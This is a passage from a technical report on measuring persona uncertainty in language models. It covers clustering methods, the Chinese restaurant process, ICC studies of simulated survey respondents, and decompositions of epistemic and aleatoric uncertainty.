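Researchers often group a model's answers by meaning to measure its uncertainty. The best-known measure, semantic entropy, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates the entropy of the groups. Walha, Gruber and colleagues explain in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) that this grouping avoids counting "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as a disagreement. *Semantic Energy* (2025) calculates each group's probability by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in it. If those probabilities aren't available, an experimenter can use the share of samples in each group instead. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that this underestimates uncertainty, as does counting the groups.

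These groups don't correspond to personas, because two personas can give the same answer and one persona can give different answers. If A and B are equally likely and each answers one question, the "yes" group contains nine answers from A for every one from B, and the "no" group contains the reverse. As before, the entropy is 1 bit whether there are two personas or one undecided villager. The mismatch can be worse with free text. The cautious neighbour and the stubborn one may both recommend waiting for the lab results, and grouping by meaning ignores the difference in wording that would tell them apart.

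*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) groups continuations both by meaning and by which of the model's internal features contributed to them, so two samples with the same meaning can fall into different groups. This could help to find personas that give the same answer for different reasons, but samples from a single persona may also differ in the features that contributed to them.

### Choosing the number of groups

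Experimenters often use the silhouette coefficient to choose the number of groups. For each sample, a is the average distance to the other members of its group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The coefficient is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the experimenter picks the number of groups with the highest average coefficient across samples. The coefficient needs at least two groups, so it cannot show that there is only one persona. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) used it with two clustering methods to sort language models by how they reason, but does not treat the resulting groups as real types.

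Clustering can also make pure chance look like a difference between personas. Suppose a judge model scores every continuation for caution, and the scores form a single bell curve. K-means with k = 2 will cut the curve in the middle, and the difference between the two halves' means will account for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. That is the same as the ICC (the between-persona share of the variance) for A and B, although these scores contain no real groups.

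The number of clusters also depends on the clustering method. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and twelve topics, including time. One clustering method found 20 to 52 clusters per topic, a second found 6 to 17, and a third found 4 to 23. In 2,150 responses that Jiang's team had collected, the first method found 42 or 44 clusters, the second found 5, and the third found 4.

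Jiang and colleagues had judged the clusters from a two-dimensional plot, which was part of the problem, since such plots captured only 25–41% of the variance in the newer data. Schaeffer and colleagues had a judge model label what each of 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some responses offering several metaphors. One metaphor dominated, followed by a long tail of rarer ones. A persona distribution could easily have the same shape, with a default speaker and many unusual ones, and "two clusters" would be a poor description of it.

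Schaeffer and colleagues also show why a similarity score needs a baseline. Jiang's team counted a similarity above 0.8 as convergence, but 20–32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. A search for personas needs a baseline too. Researchers could simulate answers from the undecided villager, cluster them the same way as the model's answers, and count the groups that appear when there is only one speaker.

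Grouping samples can also miss rare personas. In the re-test on Jiang's responses, one method ignored any group with fewer than 15 members. The malicious persona with a probability of 0.001 would contribute about two of the 2,150 samples, so that method would miss it.

### The Chinese restaurant process

Some methods infer the number of groups from the data and can conclude that there is only one. One such method uses the Chinese restaurant process, which treats samples as customers and groups as tables in a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a fixed number θ. If θ = 1 and two customers are at one table and one is at another, the fourth customer joins the pair with probability 2/4, joins the single customer with probability 1/4,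 and starts a new table with probability 1/4.

For θ = 1, the probability of a particular seating of n customers at tables of sizes x₁, x₂ and so on is

$$P(\text{seating}) = \frac{\prod_i (x_i - 1)!}{n!}$$

The method multiplies this starting probability by a measure of how well the seating explains the answers, assuming that customers at the same table should answer alike. Seating everyone together is simple but explains disagreements badly. A separate table for each customer explains every answer but is needlessly complicated.

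Suppose there are four interviews with three questions each. Two villagers say yes to everything, and two say no to everything. If the same speaker's repeated answers agree 82% of the time, as A's and B's do, the probabilities change as follows:

| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the answers | 25% | 46% | 25% | 4% |
| After seeing the answers | 0.3% | 66% | 30% | 3% |

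The result depends on the assumed rate of agreement. If repeated answers agreed only half the time, as the undecided villager's do, they would contain no information about who was speaking, but the top row would stay the same. With 100 interviews, it would still give a single group a probability of only 1%. A high probability of several groups therefore means little unless the answers are also reliable.

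In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how consistently each person answered before counting groups of people. They gave each of 1,799 participants 36 comparisons about one animal or one US politician, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", and asked each question twice. A person's two answers agreed 88% of the time, while two different people agreed only 50% of the time. With 100 people per word, their clustering method found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. The number of groups generally rose with the number of participants, so counts from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

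Failing to find groups doesn't rule out persona uncertainty. Suppose each villager has a fixed rate of saying yes, and all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The ICC is then one third, meaning that a third of the variance lies between villagers, yet the rates form a continuous range with no gaps. Their answers would have the same distribution as those from the urn described earlier. There is also no obvious reason why the moods and goals that Kang and colleagues count as part of the hidden state should form neat groups.

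### Colours, animals and politicians

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) came closest to a direct test in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They asked whether the individuals in a simulated population differ from each other or their answers only vary around a common average. They tested ten 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than current models.

In the first task, the models gave the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each of the 150 simulated people answered twice per word. In the human version, participants had picked from 88 colours, also twice. Murthy and colleagues then compared the perceptual distance between one person's two colours (ΔE internal) with the average distance between different people's colours (ΔE population):

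$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If everyone draws colours for a word from the same distribution, the two distances should be equal on average. The human participants scored 15.82 because each person was more consistent than the group.

Murthy and colleagues simulated different people in two ways, by raising the temperature from the model's default to 1.5 or 2.0 and by putting a short persona description before the question. The description gave a person's race, gender, hometown, state, age and occupation. As controls, they used no text, a random sentence from a Wikipedia article that wasn't about a person, or a random sentence with its words scrambled.

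No model reached the human score. In a regression, the coefficients were 0.294 for the prompt and 0.093 for temperature, both far smaller than 15.82. Random and scrambled text increased diversity more than the persona text did.

Scrambled text may have raised the score partly because it made answers more erratic. The formula, as printed, takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging, so noise can raise the score. Suppose everyone associates "jealousy" with either green or red, two colours 60 units apart. If half the people always choose green and half always choose red, the internal distance is 0, the population distance is about 30, and the score is 21. If everyone instead chooses by coin toss each time, each person's internal distance is either 0 or 60, but the population distance and the score stay the same. Noise can't explain the models' low scores, though, since it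 pushes scores up. Murthy and colleagues also plotted internal against population variability, and the points lay near the line of equality in every condition.

The second task used Marti's comparisons of animals and politicians, and applied the Chinese restaurant process to estimate the probability of more than one group. Murthy and colleagues give human baselines of 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Most models fell well short, and only a few models without preference training reached the human level. People showed more diversity for politicians than for animals, but the models did not. In the regression, the effect of prompt was 0.019 and the effect of temperature was −0.018.

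The human baselines are uncertain. Marti and colleagues report a near-zero probability of a single concept for every word, so the probability of several concepts would be close to 1, not 0.69 or 0.43. If they are right, the models fell even further short.

The models' answers still varied a great deal. Two simulated people agreed no more often than two humans did, but the simulated people rarely split into distinct groups. Murthy and colleagues conclude that this variability doesn't reflect structured differences between individuals the way human variability seems to. In this report's terms, most of it looks like within-persona variation or noise.

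But their design couldn't have detected personas when only the temperature changed, since every simulated person then had the same prompt. If the models answered each question in a separate run, as the description suggests, a model split evenly between personas A and B would have sampled a persona again for each question, and the simulated people wouldn't have fallen into groups. The conditions with added text don't have this problem, but they test whether a supplied persona changes the answers, so they don't show whether the model spreads probability over several personas when the prompt doesn't specify one.

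### Newer comparisons with people

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), each simulated participant produced ten ideas in a row, so a single run contained several answers from one speaker. Within a participant's list, the variety of categories grew at almost the same rate as in human lists, with slopes of 1.023 and 1.020. But without a persona prompt, the participants' average ideas clustered tightly, whereas prompts describing ordinary people spread them widely. The default model was thus more like one person with a normal range of ideas than like a crowd. Prompts describing creative people produced less varied first ideas than prompts describing ordinary people.

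Assigning different personas doesn't always make answers more varied. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that independent agents with different personas converge on the model's default answer instead of varying as a real population does. Combining different models may also add little variety. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), pooled lists from several models in a word-listing task contained about 179 different words on average, compared with 476 for human participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone produced 226.

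In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people form the same groups as the real people they represent. For each of two tasks, they gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 information about 500 respondents to a long-running Dutch survey, which in most versions included a summary of each respondent's earlier answers. The models then predicted each respondent's later answers.

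Jia and colleagues clustered real and predicted answers separately with K-means and compared the groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. In the task with the survey's regular questions, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt scored 0.011 or less, and the other scored 0.133. The average distance between the predicted and human answer distributions still fell from 0.53 without personal information to about 0.30 for the best versions. Matching how many people give each answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has reproduced the kinds of people who give those answers.

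The exact size of the failure is unclear because, for the other task, a table in the paper gives values between 0.04 and 0.32, while the text about a plot puts most values below about 0.035. It would also help to know how well the real groups match when the same respondents answer a different half of the questions. If that match is also poor, even a perfect simulation would score low.

### Fitting a mixture of personas

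Another line of work starts with the mixture formula and fits it to human text. In *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) represented each persona by a written description in the prompt. They embedded human reviews or news articles, split them into 100 clusters with K-means, and had a language model summarize each cluster as a persona. A small network then learned which personas to use for each context and chose a human-written example to add to the prompt.

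With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method produced text much closer to the human data than earlier prompting methods did. On news articles, a standard measure of the distance between the generated and human text fell to 0.95, compared with 1.98 for the best competing method. Most of the improvement depended on the examples. Removing them raised the distance to 3.69, whereas replacing the personas with 100 generic ones raised it only to 1.67. An example shows subject, length and style as well as a point of view, so a good fit doesn't establish that the hidden variable is a persona.

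Researchers also choose the number of personas. Bui and colleagues tried between 20 and 200, and more were generally better, with no sign that any particular number was the natural one. When they merged two personas into one description and supplied two examples, the distance fell further, to 0.78. We would expect merging to worsen the fit if the clusters were sharply separate types of people, though the extra example may explain the improvement.

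*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) likewise chooses personas so that their answers match a million human responses to a personality test. Both methods impose a mixture of personas from outside the model. A model that can imitate 100 personas on request might still use only one when the prompt doesn't specify one.

### Three tests of whether groups are personas

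The most basic test is to split each sample in two, assign it to a group using only the first half, and check whether the group predicts the second half, since a persona should affect both halves. Suppose we label a villager "trusting" if at least two of their first three answers are yes, and "distrustful" otherwise. The table shows how well this label predicts later answers under three accounts. The villager in the last column repeats the previous answer with probability 0.64, as before.

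| | Personas A and B | One undecided villager | One villager who repeats answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth answer fits the label | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| Tenth answer fits the label | 88% | 50% | 52% |
| After three yeses, the next three answers are mostly yes | 97% | 50% | 73% |

Testing the tenth answer is better than testing the fourth because the effect of simple copying fades. Forming the groups on one set of samples and testing them on another also helps, since software can always find groups that fit the samples it has seen. The predicted trait should also be unrelated to the subject, because a continuation that starts with the lab will probably still be about the lab in its second half, whoever is speaking.

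The last row of the table shows a second test. The experimenter keeps a longer part of one sample, resamples the rest many times, and labels only the new text. This gives a separate figure for each opening, whereas the split-half test gives only an average. Villagers who begin "yes, yes, yes" and "yes, yes, no" are both labeled "trusting", but the next answer has a 90% chance of being yes for the first and 82% for the second. Openings near the boundary between two groups will often change label. If nearly all openings do, the boundary is probably arbitrary, as it was when K-means cut the bell curve in half.

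The third test replaces the open prompt with a description of one persona and repeats the procedure with the same settings and number of samples. If the groups were personas, there should be fewer of them. With persona A fixed, 97% of interviews would get the label "trusting", compared with half under the open prompt. If the number of groups hardly changes, the groups probably reflect topics, phrasing or chance.

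A longer prompt may reduce variety whatever it describes, so the test also needs a control like those in Murthy's experiment. An equally long passage about the village's history, with nothing about the speaker, would show how much of the drop comes from the added text. The experimenter should also repeat the test with several different fixed personas, because some may vary more than others. In *Stable Personas*, where models answered a 36-point questionnaire in character, scores varied more between conversations for personas with strong traits (a standard deviation of 2.59) than for personas with weak ones (1.51).

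Nobody seems to have run all three tests on samples from one open prompt. With short interviews, the tests would take little compute. They would need 3,000 runs in total: 500 samples, ten new endings for each of 50 openings, and 500 samples for each of four fixed personas.

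## How much variation remains when the persona is fixed by the prompt?

When the prompt describes the speaker, an experimenter can measure the variation without first sorting samples into groups. The experimenter writes many persona descriptions and has the model answer the same question several times under each one, then uses the ICC to compare the spread of answers under the same description with the spread between descriptions.

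The raw share of variance explained by persona depends partly on how many answers each persona gives. A persona's average over three answers still contains a third of the chance variance in a single answer. If 1,000 personas differed only by chance, their averages would still seem to account for about 33% of the variance with three answers each, and about 5% with twenty. The standard ICC formula subtracts this chance contribution, but the raw share includes it. Two analyses of the same answers can therefore reach very different figures, especially when each persona gives only a few.

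### Self-introductions and personality tests

Xiao and colleagues had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas at temperature 0.9. Each persona was a list of 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, religion and personality traits. The team measured seven features of each text, including length, variety of vocabulary and share of first-person pronouns, and calculated a corrected ICC for each feature. The average ICC across the seven features ranged from 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, to 0.505 for Qwen3-4B. With the persona fixed by the prompt, 83% of the variation in these features remained for MiniMax-M2-Her and about half remained for Qwen3-4B.

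Xiao and colleagues call that 83% stochastic noise, but some of it may be a difference in format. MiniMax-M2-Her often narrates actions instead of introducing itself, and the two formats will differ in length and pronouns regardless of persona. The high figure for Qwen3-4B is also less impressive than it looks. This model had the least varied opening sentences of the eight, and 13.6% of its introductions began with the same pattern. A rigid template keeps the three texts for one persona similar, which raises the ICC even if the personas have little detail.

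The same personas also took a personality test, answering each question once. Their descriptions gave a low, neutral or high level for each of five traits, so the prompt already contained most of the information the test measured. Xiao and colleagues compared the high and low groups using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Human groups usually differ on such traits by a d of 0.1 to 0.5. Every model that followed the assigned levels closely had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. For two groups of equal size, a d of 6 means that 90% of the variance lies between the groups, compared with 6% for a d of 0.5.

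On 131 moral dilemmas, by contrast, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model. The prompt told the model to judge as an impartial observer, which may have weakened the persona. A political label also doesn't settle who was right in a private quarrel the way "high extraversion" nearly settles whether someone is outgoing. The share of variation between prompted personas therefore depends heavily on how much of the answer is already in the description.

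### Twenty questionnaires for each employee

Most models answer questionnaires much more consistently than those self-introductions would suggest. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran a psychometric audit to test whether models' answers behave like human questionnaire data. They described real Lithuanian employees using eleven fields, including age, position, sector and how relevant recent changes at work were to the person. They sent 30 of these profiles to each of 31 models, 20 times per profile. In every run, the model answered all 68 survey questions about work. The requested temperature was 0.7, although some services don't let users set it.

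The ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, with a median of 0.87. These figures are for scale scores, which average several questions and so cancel out some of the chance variation in single answers. The published figure for people who take such questionnaires twice is 0.78, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded it. But people may change their minds between the two sessions, whereas every run of a model starts from the same text.

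The audit also reports how much individual answers varied for one question, which asked employees to rate the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. Averaged over the models, the standard deviation was 0.21 points among the 20 answers for one profile and 0.55 among the profiles' averages. A model with these two values would have about 87% of its variance between profiles. The 30 real employees' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.83, so the profiles' averages varied less than the employees' ratings did.

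The table shows two of these employees. Respondent B is a 48-year-old factory worker who rated recent changes as hardly relevant to her (2 out of 10). Respondent C is a 29-year-old who works in services and rated them as highly relevant (9 out of 10).

| | Respondent B | Respondent C |
|---|---|---|
| Her own answer | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 20 runs | 2 every time | 2 every time |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 runs | 3 ten times, 4 ten times | 2 every time |
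| Gemini 3 Flash, 20 runs | 5 twelve times, 4 eight times | 2 nineteen times, 1 once |
| Grok 4.3, 20 runs | 4 sixteen times, 3 four times | 4 eleven times, 3 four times, 2 five times |

GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of its 560 runs on this question. About a third of the remaining variance lies between profiles, but the total variance is too small for this to reveal much about personas. Gemini 3 Flash separated the profiles more than any other model, mostly on the basis of one field, the stated relevance of the changes. Its average answers had a correlation of −0.94 with that field, as though employees who find changes irrelevant always dislike them. In the full sample of 263 employees, the correlation was only −0.14.

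Across the 31 models, a profile's average answer had a mean correlation of 0.05 with the real employee's answer to this question. A high ICC therefore means that a model responds consistently to each description, but not that its answers reflect what the described person is like.

The low temperature also makes the answers vary less than the model's own probabilities imply. At temperature 0.7, an 80–20 split between two neighbouring points on the scale becomes 88–12 if the answer is a single token, which cuts the variance by a third.

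### How much people with the same profile differ

Suchecki and Florès compared models with people on a larger scale. They built a synthetic respondent from the profile of each of their 14,000 survey participants, once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with GPT-5-mini. As described earlier, the profile accounted for about 19% of the variance in the real participants' answers. In the synthetic answers, the variance it accounted for was equal to 62% of the total human variance with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

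Repeated runs added little variation, equal to about 12% of the human variance that the profile leaves unexplained, or about 0.10 in these units (0.12 × 0.81). For the two models, the profile therefore had roughly five to six times as much effect as the repeated runs.

The 0.81 for people includes both lasting differences between people who share a profile and passing moods or slips. Suchecki and Florès allow for human reliability anywhere between 0.5 and 1, where reliability is the share of the variance that would recur if the same people answered again. At 0.5, passing variation makes up half of the total, the profile 19%, and lasting differences between people with the same profile the other 31%. At 1, there is no passing variation. The models' 0.10 is thus a plausible amount of variation for one person answering the same question repeatedly, but far too small for a series of different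 people who fit the profile.

The correlations also suggest that the profile determines a model's answer much more strongly than it determines a person's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. The synthetic answers correlated with the estimated average answer for the profile at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini). The real participants' answers correlated with that average at only 0.44, because most people aren't typical of their profile. The synthetic answers correlated with the answer of the particular person behind the profile at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini).

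In *Probable but Not Valid*, an October follow-up to the Lithuanian audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) fitted a regression to 163 employees and used it to forecast the answers of 100 others from their profiles. The forecasts were only 1.0% better than forecasts based on the 163 employees' answer frequencies alone. A random person who fits one of these profiles should therefore be almost as hard to predict as a random employee.

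They then turned the 20 repeated answers for each profile into a forecast. This reused the August data, so it isn't an independent replication. The median entropy of these forecasts was 0.46 bits (0.32 nats, the unit used in the audit), compared with 1.96 bits for the employees' answer frequencies. This is about the same variation as a choice among 1.4 equally likely options for the models and 3.9 for the employees.

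The low temperature can't explain a gap this large. On the question about disliking changes, the 30 employees' real answers have an entropy of 1.70 bits. Applying a temperature of 0.7 to the frequencies of those answers would only reduce the entropy to 1.58 bits.

The narrow answers also made poor forecasts. In all 31 models, the answers pooled over every profile predicted an employee better than the 20 answers for that employee's own profile did. The models therefore gave confident answers based on fields that provide very little information.

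### One description, several possible speakers

All of these studies treat a description as a persona, but even a list of 26 attributes leaves out a person's name, childhood and sense of humour, and the eleven fields about an employee leave out much more. Thousands of people could match either description. If the model takes on a different one of these people in each run, repeated draws from one description will mix personas, just as draws from an open prompt may.

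Write D for the description, Z for the persona and Y for the answer. The law of total variance then gives three parts instead of two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{between descriptions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D, Z] \mid D)\big]}_{\text{between personas that fit one description}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid D, Z)\big]}_{\text{within one persona}}$$

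Repeated draws measure the first part and the sum of the other two. For example, take the villagers again, where persona A says yes with probability 0.9 and persona B with probability 0.1. One description, "a villager who reads the county's letters", makes the speaker A with probability 0.8. Another, "a villager who throws the county's letters away", makes the speaker A with probability 0.2. Under the first description the model says yes 74% of the time, and under the second 26%. If the experimenter uses both equally often, the variance divides like this:

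| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two descriptions | 0.058 | 23% |
| Between personas that fit one description | 0.102 | 41% |
| Within one persona | 0.090 | 36% |

Differences between personas account for 64% of the variance, but an experimenter who treated each description as a single persona would report an ICC of 0.23 and attribute the other 77% to chance.

A fixed description may cover several personas, so the spread that remains under it is an upper bound on within-persona variation at the experiment's sampling settings. For MiniMax-M2-Her's self-introductions, the bound is 83% of the variance, which rules out very little. For the median model in the August audit, within-persona variation accounts for at most 13% of the variance in scale scores.

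The narrow answers are also evidence against the idea that each run draws a random person who fits the description. If a model did this accurately for the Lithuanian profiles, its answers would vary nearly as much as the employees' own. The models in the audit seem to settle on one type of employee for each profile, or at least on one typical answer.

The October audit also covers fourteen decision models, which return a probability for every point of the rating scale instead of writing an answer, so the variation under one profile can be calculated without sampling. Given the same profiles as the text-writing models, they behaved differently, with only 2% to 30% of the variance in their answers lying between profiles. The other 70% to 98% remained when the profile was fixed. Yet the decision models ranked employees about as well as the text-writing models and the regression did.

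The remaining variation thus depends strongly on the kind of model as well as on the description. As with the undecided villager, we can't tell from the probabilities for one question whether a decision model is averaging over many employees who fit the profile or describing a single employee who is very unsure.

Shortening the descriptions can test whether a model averages over the people who fit them. With no description, the villagers' total variance is still 0.25, but the 0.058 that was between descriptions is now between repeated draws. A model that averages over speakers should show the same shift whenever a description loses a detail, as long as the overall mix of speakers stays the same. A model that always gives a typical answer would lose the variation between descriptions without gaining any between draws.

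Suchecki and Florès ran the first half of such a test by removing the three most influential attributes from the profiles. This cut the variation explained by the persona by about half, and the remaining attributes made up for only 14–19% of the lost contribution. The second half would be to run each shortened profile many times and check whether the lost variation reappears between runs.

### Correlated answers under one description

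Comparing two answers from the same run can also show that one description covers several speakers. For "a villager who reads the county's letters", the two answers agree 82% of the time if the speaker is either A or B, but 62% of the time if there is only one villager, who says yes 74% of the time and answers each question independently.

The August audit's data can help distinguish persona uncertainty from sampling noise because each run includes answers to 68 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Respondent B a 3 in half of the runs and a 4 in the other half. If the model was portraying two different employees, the runs with a 4 should also show more dislike of change elsewhere in the questionnaire, but they should not if it was portraying a single employee who wavered between 3 and 4.

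Such a correlation could also come from copying. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė noticed that the models' answers to different scales agreed too closely, and the August audit offers two hypotheses. The model may reduce a detailed profile to one general quality, such as "hardworking", and answer everything accordingly, which would be a kind of persona. Or it may be copying, by choosing a point on the scale early and reusing it for questions with similar wording. The audit didn't test which is right.

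The earlier advice to estimate copying from a fixed persona and subtract it is therefore safe only if the description fits just one speaker. If A and B both fit, some of the correlation under that description comes from differences between the speakers, and subtracting all of it would underestimate the between-persona part under the open prompt. A more detailed description helps, as does comparing traits connected only through the speaker.

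The October audit suggests that the text-writing models add differences between people that aren't in the profiles. Such unrecorded differences make people's answers to different questions correlate, and the models' answers correlate more strongly. The average correlation between questions had a median of 0.36 across 47 of these models, compared with 0.25 for the same 100 people's own answers.

The models probably do not invent these differences afresh in every run. The median ICC is 0.87, so most of the variation in scale scores recurs when the same profile is sent again, and new inventions can account for only a small part of it. A stronger reaction to the profile explains more, as when Gemini 3 Flash built an attitude to change from one field. The invented employee would then be nearly the same each time.

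Splitting the questionnaire into separate requests would remove the copying, but it also changes the answers. When the August audit sent the questions in twelve parts to five models, average scores shifted noticeably for every model, most strongly for Llama 4 Maverick. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the separate answers differ from the original ones only because the copying is gone.

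### From described personas to an open prompt

Even if answers differ widely between described personas, samples from an open prompt may not be a mixture of those personas, because the descriptions may elicit personas that the model would rarely produce without them. If the samples were such a mixture, the answer distribution under the open prompt would be a weighted average of the distributions under the descriptions.

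The October audit contains a rough version of this comparison, although Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran it for another purpose. They sent the questions to thirteen of the decision models without any profile and compared the results with the average over 100 profiles. Without a profile, Clef Flash's probabilities were 75% worse at forecasting the 100 employees' answers than the answer frequencies of the other 163 employees. Its average over profiles was only 18% worse, so the two distributions must be quite different. For Jev 1.13, the figures were 40% and 15%.

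The match was much closer for some models, including two versions of Decider, with 10% in both cases. But adding a profile moved Decider's expected answers by only 4% of the scale on average, so the close match provides little evidence about a mixture.

The mismatch in Clef Flash doesn't rule out a mixture either. The model may draw on a different range of employees from the 100 in the sample, and so weight the same profiles differently. The request without a profile was also odd, since the model still had to answer as "this employee".

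A fairer test would allow the personas any weights. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged, so if no description raises the rate of yes above 70% but the open prompt gives 90%, the open distribution can't be a mixture of those described personas. Passing this test is only weak evidence of a mixture, because on a single yes-or-no question, two descriptions with rates on either side of the open rate can always be weighted to match it.

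Collecting several answers per run makes the test stricter, because the same weights must reproduce whole patterns of answers. Suppose one description produces two yeses in 81% of runs and another in 1%, and the open prompt produces a yes to each question half the time. Equal weights then predict two yeses in 41% of runs from the open prompt. An observed rate of 25% would rule out this mixture, even though it matches the rate for each question.

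## Is persona uncertainty epistemic or aleatoric, and which methods can measure it?

Suppose the samples from an open prompt are an equal mixture of persona A, who says yes 90% of the time, and persona B, who says yes 10% of the time. If half the real villagers are like A and half are like B, the model's mixture matches the population exactly, but the model still gives yes a probability of only 50%. Machine learning research distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information and shrinks when that information arrives, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much is known.

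Persona uncertainty seems to be both epistemic and aleatoric. More training can't reduce it, because the model has already learned how common each type of villager is and the prompt doesn't say which type is speaking. But another sentence from the villager would reduce it. After one yes-or-no answer, the mutual information between the persona and the next answer falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21.

### More training or more context

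The contradiction disappears once we specify what the model may learn. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, treat a prompt as an incomplete description of what the user has in mind, which they call the intent. "Who won the race?", for example, leaves out which race. They split the expected loss of a model's prediction into three parts. If we measure the loss in bits, the split is

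$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid Z)}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; Z)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here Z is the intent, p is the true distribution of answers to the prompt, and q is the model's distribution. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the extra loss from predicting with q when p is true.

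We can apply this to personas by letting Z be the villager. Take a model that wrongly assumes 80% of villagers are like A. It gives a yes a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while the true rate is 0.5. Its expected loss is 1.19 bits per answer:

| Part | Bits | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.19 | More training data about villagers |
| Specification | 0.53 | Context that identifies the villager |
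| Residual aleatoric | 0.47 | Nothing, unless we divide the personas more finely |

Persona uncertainty is the specification part. Vashurin and colleagues classify it as aleatoric when the model has only the prompt, but note that clarification would reduce it. They credit Sale and colleagues (2026) with the general argument that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available. Defining epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty that more information would reduce" is therefore incomplete unless we specify whether the information is training data or context.

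The kind of uncertainty also depends on who writes the villager's words. If a real villager is typing, there is a fact about what sort of person she is, and the model can be wrong about it. If the model generates the interview, no villager exists until the text indicates one, as the guessing games showed, so the uncertainty is more like that about a coin nobody has tossed yet. The first generated answer partly settles who is speaking, whereas a real villager's first answer would partly reveal it. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so measuring them can't distinguish the two.

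### Training a model on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues, who proved the result about pairs and covariance, turned it into a training method. They compare the model to a student who looks at someone else's answer. An expert gains nothing by cheating, so the amount that a model gains is a measure of what it didn't know. The method has three steps:

1. Collect two independent answers to each question, for instance from two randomly chosen experts.
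2. Train the model to predict the first answer, and then the second answer with the first one in view.
3. To test an answer y, calculate its probability twice: once as the first answer, and once as the second answer after the model has seen y as the first.

The epistemic variance follows from the earlier formula for a yes, now applied to any answer y:

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\big]$$

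where p(y | y) is the probability of y after the model has seen y. If seeing the answer doesn't change the prediction, the variance is zero.

The method comes with a guarantee if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning that among all questions with the same predicted probabilities for pairs, the pairs occur at those rates. The average squared gap between the predicted and true probability of an answer then equals V, so at most a fraction β of questions can have a gap of √(V/β) or more. With V = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, for example, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of questions. With V = 0.16 and the same β, the limit is 1.8, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For yes-or-no answers, a separate set of pairs can also correct a badly calibrated variance estimate, without assumptions about how the answers arise.

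Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The best version predicted an average squared error of 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight separately trained networks, a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, predicted 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. The eight networks made similar errors, so their predictions differed little even where they were wrong.

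They also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. Asked about digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, the model could give many replies, such as "That's an even number" or "Sure, that's six". The replies vary partly because of phrasing and partly because of uncertainty about the digit. Dividing the probability of a reply by its probability after cheating gives a confidence score that separates the two. The score was 0.53 for "That's an even number", close to the chance that a random digit is even, and 0.25 for "Sure, that's six".

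For the villagers, the result depends on how the experimenter collects the pairs of answers. If the two answers come from different villagers, the first carries no information about the second. The probability of a second yes stays at 50%, and the epistemic variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If both answers come from the same villager, a first yes raises that probability to 82%, which gives the earlier figure of 0.16. Both results are correct because they concern different predictions. The model's 50% is exactly right for a random villager, but the probability for a particular villager depends on which one she is, and the model doesn't have that information.

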